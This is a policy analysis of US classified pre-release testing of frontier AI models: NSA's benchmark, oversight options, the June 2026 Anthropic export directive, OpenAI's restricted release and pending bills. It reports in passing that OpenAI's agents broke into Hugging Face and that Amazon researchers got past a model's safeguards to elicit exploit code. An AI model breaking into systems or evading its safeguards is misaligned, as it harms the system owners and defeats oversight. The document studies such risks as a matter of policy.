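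None of this does much to justify withholding all seven pages of the framework. A foreign spy gains nothing from learning how many days a developer has to respond to a finding, or whether the government must delete its copy of a model. If a few sentences describe NSA's methods, officials could black them out and release the rest. Agencies needed a pause in June, when the order was a week old, but it is harder to defend in December.

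### Mistakes that nobody outside can find

Tests of AI models often contain errors, and outsiders are good at finding them. In 2024, OpenAI asked programmers to check 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a programming test that academics had built. OpenAI discarded about two-thirds of the tasks, mostly because the instructions were vague or the grading could reject correct answers. OpenAI could do this check only because the academics had published the test.

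A similar fault in a secret benchmark could change a decision. In the earlier hypothetical, the threshold for review was 60 percent on 50 hacking tasks. If a broken grading script recorded every attempt at eight of those tasks as a failure, a model that really solves 64 percent of such tasks would score about 54 percent (0.64 × 42 ÷ 50) and escape review. NSA's own staff might notice the fault, but the developer would have no reason to complain about a low score, and nobody else would know that the test had taken place.

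Outsiders can check sensitive work if they are given access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company published a 37-page report on the attack. The same day, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on roughly 1,300 records of the agents' actions. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's silence, which leaves those evaluators unable to tell whether the federal review tests for such behaviour. The comparison is a little generous to OpenAI, since the company chose whom to invite, but outsiders did check its account within about six weeks.

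If NSA designates a model that should have stayed below the threshold, the developer has a reason to object but no right of appeal.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no one qualified to catch mistakes. Government agencies often do both jobs. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, sets the standards for drug trials and then judges whether a drug meets them. Unlike NSA, though, it does so publicly. It publishes its guidance, and a company that disagrees with a decision can use the evidence to challenge it in court.

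NSA also has its own uses for the models. A designation can give the agency up to 30 days with an unreleased model that may be an excellent hacking tool, so it has a reason to set the threshold low. There is already a partial check on NSA's ability to keep secret the software flaws that a model finds. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, several departments, including Commerce and Homeland Security, decide together whether to tell a manufacturer about a newly discovered flaw. NSA runs the secretariat for that process. The charter does not cover models themselves, so it does not settle whether the agency may keep a version of a model without safeguards.

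Outsiders have little evidence of how strong NSA's own interest is. In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued for records of how the agency uses AI. Officials had boasted of finishing studies and roadmaps on the subject, according to the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024). The ACLU of Florida wrote that the government had not released any of the documents, even in redacted form.

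### Five possible checks

Each of the main remedies would put different people in a position to find a mistake.

| Remedy | Who would see the secret material | Most useful against | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summaries | Nobody new | Unexplained delays and silence | Faults in secret questions |
| Cleared congressional committees | Some members and staff | Misuse of models; neglect | Most technical errors |
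| Inspectors general | Auditors inside government | Political pressure; broken rules | Errors that need fixing within days |
| Appeal for developers | A cleared panel | Wrongful designation | Dangerous models that scored too low |
| Federally funded research centres | Outside scientists with clearances | Faulty tests and thresholds | Pressure from the agencies that fund them |

Public summaries would be the quickest to introduce. CAISI's published reports already show how to describe a hacking test without giving away a working attack. For the classified benchmark, NSA could publish yearly figures on how many models it assessed, how many were covered, how long the decisions took and how often a developer strengthened its safeguards afterwards. There is a precedent for publishing figures about a secret programme, since intelligence officials have released yearly counts of surveillance orders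 and targets since 2014. Monthly figures would reveal too much, because a count of one in a month with only one major release would identify the model. But readers would have to trust whoever wrote the summaries, because they could not tell whether the secret answers were right.

Members of the congressional intelligence committees can read classified reports, question NSA's director in private and cut the agency's budget. They could ask whether NSA has used a model for spying after obtaining it for testing, which no public summary would reveal. They are much less likely to find a broken grading script, and a member who did could not tell the public. Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the framework, so the committees would first have to insist on seeing it.

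Inspectors general are watchdogs inside departments and agencies. Those at NSA and the Commerce Department can read secret files, interview staff under oath and publish their findings with the sensitive parts removed. They would be the best people to establish whether anyone at the White House had asked CAISI to change a report. Their investigations take months, so they could not correct a mistake during a 30-day review. They are also vulnerable to pressure. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once in January 2025.

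A simple appeal could work within the 30 days. The developer would ask for a second test on fresh tasks, and a cleared panel from outside NSA would compare the results. The developer would also need an advocate who could see the evidence. British courts use "special advocates" in cases involving secret intelligence. These lawyers have clearances and represent a person's interests, but they generally cannot discuss the case with that person after seeing the secret evidence.

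A second test would prevent some wrong designations, but it would also let more models that should be covered avoid designation. With the 60 percent threshold, a model that really solves 55 percent of tasks has about a 29 percent chance of solving at least 30 of 50 and being wrongly designated. If a second test of the same size could overturn the decision, that chance would fall to about 8 percent (0.29²). But a model that solves 64 percent of tasks, and so should be covered, would have two chances to score below the threshold, and its chance of avoiding designation would rise from about 23 percent to about 40 percent. The panel could reduce this problem by judging both sets of tasks together. It still would not hear about dangerous models that scored too low the first time, because no developer would appeal a decision not to designate its model.

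The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centres as assessors is the only one of the five that brings in new technical experts before a decision is made. The centres are non-profit organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation suggests the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a centre run by the MITRE corporation and another by the Institute for Defense Analyses. All have secure premises and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

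Scientists at such a centre could run the benchmark on models whose abilities they already know, look for tasks with faulty grading and check whether the threshold makes sense. Doing this before a developer submitted a model would use none of the 30 days. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already have staff and contracts.

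The centres' weakness is that they are independent of the developers but not of the government. The Federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and those relationships do help with access. But the Defense Department, which includes NSA, would choose the assessors, and NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that relies on NSA for most of its work might hesitate to report that NSA's benchmark was badly designed. The Energy Department or Congress could choose the assessor instead, and an inspector general could receive a copy of every assessment so that NSA could not quietly ignore one.

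### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has kept the AI Security Institute, which publishes findings, separate from GCHQ, the British counterpart of NSA. The institute belongs to the science and technology department, while GCHQ handles codes and cyber intelligence. The two work closely together. GCHQ's director joined the advisory board of the institute's predecessor in 2023, and when the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it told staff to draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. But the institute does not decide which models need a review, and the government has not given it hacking operations of its own.

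The institute publishes a good deal about named American models, some of it unfavourable. It recently published a paper on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks and a report on the summer's incident, in which it also admitted its own mistakes. CAISI has published nothing comparable about an American model since the joint reports of late 2024, so Americans can learn more about the dangers of American AI from the British government than from their own.

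The institute also withholds a lot. In May 2024 it published results for five leading models but identified them only by colours. It reported that models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training, but it kept the questions private. Outsiders cannot tell which of its tests, if any, use secret intelligence. British freedom of information law covers the institute's department but gives absolute protection to anything from GCHQ, so a lawsuit like Protect Democracy's would also fail to uncover the most secret work in Britain.

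CAISSI could copy the colour codes without a new law. The codes would show the public whether the most capable American models were becoming more dangerous and whether safeguards were keeping up, without naming the company that had volunteered its model. Specialists could probably still guess some of the names because only five developers have agreements, especially if one model was far ahead of the rest.

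## Is taking part voluntary in practice?

The government is not known to have punished any developer for refusing a test. But in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, even though officials had helped test their safeguards before launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model because the White House asked it to. A developer that wants to refuse a test now has to consider what else the government could do to it.

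### Declining the review and declining the label

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer chooses whether to hand over a model for review, but it has less say over whether NSA assesses the model and designates it as covered. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* concluded that developers cannot opt out of the assessment and designation. It quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as saying that developers can decline the program but not the label.

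NSA can't run its benchmark on an unreleased closed model until somebody gives it access, but once the model is on sale, the agency can use it much as any customer would. A developer can therefore probably postpone designation until release, when a pre-release review would no longer serve a purpose. The order attaches no duty or penalty to designation, but there is a risk to the developer that customers or export officials might treat a designated model differently.

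### The directive to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected security teams. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

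Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about this, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic considered the finding minor. It reported that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

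The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Officials had regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

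The order's legal basis is doubtful. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

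Neither provision establishes that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable users receive only answers, not the weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can train rival models on the answers, a practice called distillation. But according to the essay, the rules exempt compiled software from deemed exports even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

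Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic. He found the authority plausible on its face, but he wrote the day before the letter became public. He suggested that Commerce might treat answers that contained information needed for a cyberattack as controlled technology in themselves. That theory would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking every foreign user. At least one company sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so a judge may never have to settle the question.

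The government first allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

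Anthropic had cooperated with government testers and still lost its product to the directive, which is arguably a worse lesson for other developers than a penalty for refusing a test would have been. If Sacks's account is right, the company also turned down a voluntary request and then received a compulsory order. Testing was part of how the dispute ended, and Anthropic promised more of it on the day the controls were lifted, though the published record doesn't show that Commerce demanded testing as a condition of lifting them.

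### Is this licensing under another name?

On 25 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and gave officials the names of customers to comment on. CAISI did further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the company had a "green light" for wide release.

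OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and no known law stopped it from launching on 26 June. But like an applicant for a licence, it submitted its product, waited for officials to test it and released it after they approved. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" regime built from existing legal powers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) includes both comments and a warning that officials who publish no criteria and hear no appeals can favour one company over another.

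Pressure could also come from outside government. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers take part, the review could become a standard of care. If a hospital then sued a developer over an attack carried out with the developer's model, its lawyers would ask why the developer had not sent the model for review when every competitor had. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) cites the reporting of software flaws as a precedent. That reporting began as voluntary cooperation and became hard to avoid once insurers, auditors and government buyers expected it.

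The administration's defenders can point to the order, which sets no penalty for staying out and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Sacks argued that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 let companies comply without delaying their releases. Meta had no agreement with the White House in June, and there is no public sign that it suffered for this.

The charge of licensing fits what happened in June much better than it fits the order. The August framework did not yet exist, so officials were improvising, and a company could not know what would satisfy them. That is why OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the administration to codify a process in place of case-by-case decisions, a request reported in Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The August framework only partly meets that request, because nobody outside can read it.

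### The Pentagon's blacklist

The Pentagon had already shown in early 2026 that refusing a different government request can have serious consequences for a company. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not drop its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

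In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and struck down one designation on 27 August. Lin wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with a company it was calling a saboteur. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

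The other designation rests on a 2018 law that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts. The agency's head must find in writing that this is necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend this designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing government work, and that the Pentagon could not be sure it would perform when needed.

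Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

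Neither court considered whether a developer must submit a model for testing, and Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI stayed in place throughout the dispute. But the September ruling could still matter for testing, because the majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim on the ground that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. If the Pentagon made pre-release testing an essential term, the same claim might also fail for a developer that refused. The Pentagon would still have to show that an untested model posed a supply-chain risk, which the law defines as a risk of sabotage or manipulation. That would be hard to show, though perhaps less so since the September ruling.

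### Ending contracts under NSPM-11

President Trump's June memorandum on AI in the national security agencies turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy. It tells agencies to end contracts and subcontracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its principles. One of those principles is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets the clause as directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

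Declining a danger test is not on the list of offences. The memorandum's call for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" is addressed to agencies, not companies, though an official could try to argue that declining conflicts with it. The clause gives testing some protection. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, and the White House text names "test and evaluation arrangements" as a possible reason for one. An agency could therefore keep testing a company's models after cancelling its other contracts with that company. Breaking Defense saw the waiver as the way NSA could keep using Mythos.

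### The reported request to pause cryptography research

On 3 December, The New York Times reported that NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the story relied on unnamed sources and that neither company nor NSA had confirmed it. On 5 December, the two companies disclosed in a joint statement that their models had found weaknesses in encryption now in use. They had restricted access to the findings but announced no pause. NSA then pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI down, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

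If the report is accurate, the request went well beyond the executive order, which gives NSA no role in deciding what companies may research. VandeHei likened the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. The comparison is fair about the secrecy, but a regulator can enforce its decisions, and no source has identified a law that supports this request. NSA is also awkwardly placed to make the request because, as a code-breaking agency, it has an interest both in getting dangerous flaws fixed and in learning about them before anyone else.

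### Reasons to say yes

Developers would have good reasons to take part even if the government had no way to hurt them. Government testers find flaws, as they did in ChatGPT Agent. Companies that join the new clearinghouse may also hear early about weaknesses in the software they depend on, but Ropes & Gray cautions that a court could subpoena what they share there.

Companies also have financial reasons to take part. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would worry about a company whose best product the government might switch off at any moment. Testing before launch makes a sudden shutdown less likely, though Fable 5 shows that it does not rule one out. It also lets the company tell cautious customers that the government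 has tested its product.

The review may add little burden when it overlaps with work the developer would do anyway. OpenAI, for example, planned two more weeks of attacks on its own safeguards while GPT-5.6 was in limited release. Some developers also want the government involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the June directive that officials should be able to block a dangerous model, provided that outside experts had assessed it and there were protections against political favouritism. If a company with those views agrees to testing, that is weak evidence that it was coerced.

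### What a president can require without Congress

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to command a private company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without such authority, even during the Korean War. Collin Hogue-Spears, an executive at the software security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that voluntary review is therefore "the legal ceiling", since existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for making developers submit models. This is his opinion, not a court ruling, but the laws that officials have used or might use largely support it.

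| Legal power | Use against AI developers so far | Could it compel a developer to submit a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Anthropic, June 2026 | Not directly, but officials could make testing a condition of a licence |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Anthropic, over limits on military use | No; the developer can refuse and lose the contracts |
| Contract termination under NSPM-11 | No known case over testing | No, for the same reason |
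| Emergency economic powers | None known against a US model | Unlikely; the law protects "informational materials" and mainly concerns foreign dealings |
| Defense Production Act | Reports of safety test results, under Biden | Untested |

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, has come closest to compelling cooperation with testing. President Biden relied on it in an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their own safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Reporting test results is a much smaller demand than handing over the model, and no court appears to have decided whether the Act's powers to collect information extend to a model's weights. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress renews it periodically.

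Export licences are the more practical route, because every leading developer has foreign customers and staff. If the courts accepted that using a model over the internet is an export, Commerce could require a licence for each new frontier model and grant it only after NSA had tested the model. The order's clause on licensing would not prevent this. A developer could still refuse the test, but it would have to give up its foreign users and keep its foreign engineers away from the model.

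## Should classified testing be required by law?

A president probably cannot use an executive order alone to make a developer submit a model for testing, so a lasting requirement would have to come from Congress. Many people who want Congress to act ask for a "national standard", but they use the phrase to mean three different things.

A measurement standard is a shared method of testing. It would set how many attempts a model gets at each task, how much computing power it may use and how testers report their uncertainty, so officials could compare an NSA score with one from CAISI. A testing mandate is a legal duty to hand over a model. Federal preemption is one national rule that replaces state laws.

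Common testing methods, a testing mandate and preemption of state law can each exist without the others. NSPM-11 ordered agencies to write common testing methods but put no duty on companies. Congress could mandate testing without any agreed method. Preemption could cancel California's rules for frontier developers without any testing taking place.

Supporters of a national standard often disagree about what it should do. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want testing to be mandatory, and their bill would leave state laws in place. Representative Jay Obernolte wants to give developers "clear rules of the road" and avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, objected to Obernolte's earlier draft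 and wants a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Three proposals in Congress

Of the three main proposals, only Hawley and Blumenthal's would require classified testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme of "standardized and classified testing" for any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, supply their code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

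The ban on release covers open-weight models but not internal use. The duty to take part, however, applies to anyone who takes steps to start a large enough training run, so the department could ask for a model months before release, much earlier than under the August framework.

The bill would block a release if the developer refused the test, but not if the model did badly. If the department found that a model could help design a nerve agent, it would send the developer a formal report, and the developer could still release the model. The bill also sets no time limit for a test, so a developer might argue that it had taken part by delivering its weights the day before launch, or the department might argue that a company had to wait a year.

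This makes more sense if the programme is mainly meant to inform Congress, which is its stated purpose. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing, and the programme would end after seven years. The bill would also require the department to develop options for managing "superintelligence", and it names nationalization as one of them. It uses the term for autonomous AI that at least matches people at most tasks and might escape their control.

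The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June 2026, relies mainly on private auditors. CAISI would license them, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. The draft would also write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. That is ten times CAISI's current budget. The extra money might do more for government testing than a mandate would, but Congress would still have to appropriate it.

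In July the same two sponsors turned part of the draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The bill leaves out the money for CAISI and would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the private auditors. The largest developers would have to let an auditor see unredacted records and systems, and the auditor would report at least every six months, including on models used only internally.

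The bill contains no government testing programme, but it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that the model would contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An auditor who found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
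|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or audits | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | Private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Classified testing | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Audits above $500 million in annual revenue | Basic duties above 10²⁶ operations; full assessments if the developer also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
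| Can the government block release? | Yes, if the developer does not take part | No special power; courts can order compliance | Yes, by emergency order |
| State law | No provision | Overrides laws on developing AI models for three years | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, with no end date |

A classified test would be hard to use under the FRONTIER Act. A developer that challenged an emergency order could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show the developer "all information" behind the order. The bill makes no exception for classified information. If the order rested on NSA's classified benchmark, the Secretary would have to reveal the evidence, find someone at the company with the right clearance, or rely on other evidence. Congress could solve this by letting an advocate with a clearance review the evidence on the company's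 behalf.

### Where the bills stand

None of the three is close to becoming law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and had not moved as of June 2026, according to the bill tracker Legisletter. The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still hoping for a committee session on it in September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he also wanted to add language on containing AI models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

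Other AI bills have done slightly better. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 16 September, ten members from both parties urged House leaders to act on what they called "warning shots", according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

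The annual defence bill is the most likely way around this, because Congress passes one every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed a version for 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The research and testing title of the December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists a pilot project on automated data security for AI systems but no requirement that developers submit models. The bill could still contain such a requirement, because it might fit better in the intelligence or Energy Department provisions.

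Supporters of a mandate can take little encouragement from past defence bills. Congressional leaders failed to agree on an AI package for the 2025 bill, Axios (2024) reported. According to MeriTalk, the 2026 bill set standards for the government's own use of AI. MeriTalk also reported that negotiators left out a proposal to override state AI laws, even though President Trump supported it.

### What the companies have asked for

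In 2023 the industry asked for more regulation than Congress is now considering. Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* proposed that a new agency license the most capable models and the data centres that run them, and that the models undergo extensive testing before release. Microsoft would have been well placed to get a licence for its own data centres. OpenAI's Sam Altman also told a Senate committee that year that a new agency should license powerful models.

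By March 2025, when the White House invited ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership in which companies would share knowledge and access with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. That August, OpenAI suggested to California's governor that the state treat developers as complying with its rules if they had a testing agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. Federal testing, classified or unclassified, would then have replaced state regulation for those developers, even though OpenAI could have left its federal agreement at any time.

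In its submission to the White House, Google also asked for a national framework for frontier models in place of differing state rules. A single set of rules would save both companies money, and both would probably find a voluntary federal system less burdensome than an enforceable state one.

In its submission, Anthropic asked the government to keep its AI testing centre and to build secure facilities for testing models for national security risks. Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, although it would have preferred a federal law. In June 2026 its chief executive called for officials to have the power to block dangerous models, which is the closest any of these companies has recently come to asking for a mandate. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so a law requiring such testing would cost it less than it would cost its rivals.

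Scale AI sells testing, and in 2023 its then chief executive, Alexandr Wang, urged a House armed services subcommittee to have AI systems tested before the military deployed them. The Pentagon hired Scale the next year to help develop tests for language models. Scale might want to become a licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act, but it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. That could be difficult, since Meta bought 49 percent of the company in 2025.

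The companies' latest joint promise, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is voluntary. President Trump announced on 29 September 2026 that the heads of the largest technology and AI companies had signed it. They agreed to maintain internal controls and work with outside auditors, who would check that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". Trump called the pact "morally binding". It has no stated penalty, and the companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump also promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not name its members.

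The pact is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Like the pact, the Act would let developers choose their auditors, but it would also require licences and published summaries. The pact also doesn't address questions that only people with access to government secrets can answer.

### The case for a mandate

At present, a developer that waits for a government review can lose customers to one that does not. If two companies finish similar models on the same day and only one spends 30 days in review, the other gets a month's head start. A mandate would impose the same wait on both. It would also cover developers that have no testing agreement and models that a cooperative developer would prefer not to submit.

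Hawley argues that the risks of AI have grown "unchecked and underreported" (*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Economic incentives are also a reason to distrust voluntary testing. A developer collects the revenue from a new model, but a hospital or bank attacked with it bears most of the damage, so the developer has too little reason to delay a launch.

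One objection to a mandate is that the leading American developers already cooperate. A mandate would add little for a company that gives the government a model without safeguards and enough time to test it. Its main benefit would be to cover developers outside the agreements and open-weight models, which the August framework leaves out. It would have less effect on Chinese models. The Hawley-Blumenthal ban applies to any person, but a company in Beijing could post its weights on a foreign website and ignore the fines.

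A mandate could also make the results less secret, because officials would no longer have to worry that an embarrassing report might lead a developer to stop cooperating.

The similarity of existing state laws weakens the argument for a single national rule. The FRONTIER Act would override parts of frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's own office calls "closely related". A company that complies with one has probably done much of the work for the others. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the earlier draft would turn the current floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from requiring developers to give outside evaluators access to their models. If Congress takes that power from the states, it should at least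 require federal testing in exchange.

Developers would gain more from clear limits on the government. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August. The FRONTIER Act would require officials, including the president, to follow its procedure when restricting a model for imminent catastrophic risk. Had the Act been in force when Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026, Commerce would have had to explain how the flaws Amazon found threatened 50 people or $1 billion, which would have been hard. But officials could try to avoid the limit by giving another reason, such as foreign access to technology.

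### Delay, cost and open models

A mandatory test could slow every release, and a shortage of testers would make the delay worse. Suppose five developers each release a model every six weeks and each review takes 30 days. The government would be testing an average of about 3.6 models at once (5 × 30 ÷ 42). CAISSI would struggle to do that on $10 million a year. If the law banned release until testing finished, the queue could delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

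Congress could set a deadline for testing, as it did for merger reviews. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials ask for more information or sue. A similar rule for AI would force testers to concentrate on the most worrying models. But an overworked agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through, so testers would need the power to extend it once if they had evidence of a serious problem.

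The cost to small developers depends on how the law defines a developer. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations is too expensive for most start-ups. It would take about 69 million chip-hours at 400 trillion useful operations a second, or roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. But the Hawley-Blumenthal bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" such a model. A ten-person company that retrained a large open-weight model to read medical records might face a minimum fine of $1 million a day. A better law would exempt small companies unless their changes added dangerous abilities.

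The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by tying its heavier duties to spending and revenue. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that it would reach only a "handful of companies". But a model that was cheap to train can still be dangerous. As training methods improve, developers will need fewer operations to reach the same ability, yet the Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. NSA's cyber benchmark is a better trigger in principle because it measures what a model can do. A law could use computing power to decide which models get a quick test and ability to decide which get a full one.

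A testing requirement would place an unusual burden on open-weight developers, because they often give their models away and would have no sales to cover the cost of a delay. But they would have less to lose by handing over their weights, since they plan to publish them anyway. Testing before release matters more for these models, because even an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could not recall downloaded copies.

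### Speech and trade secrets

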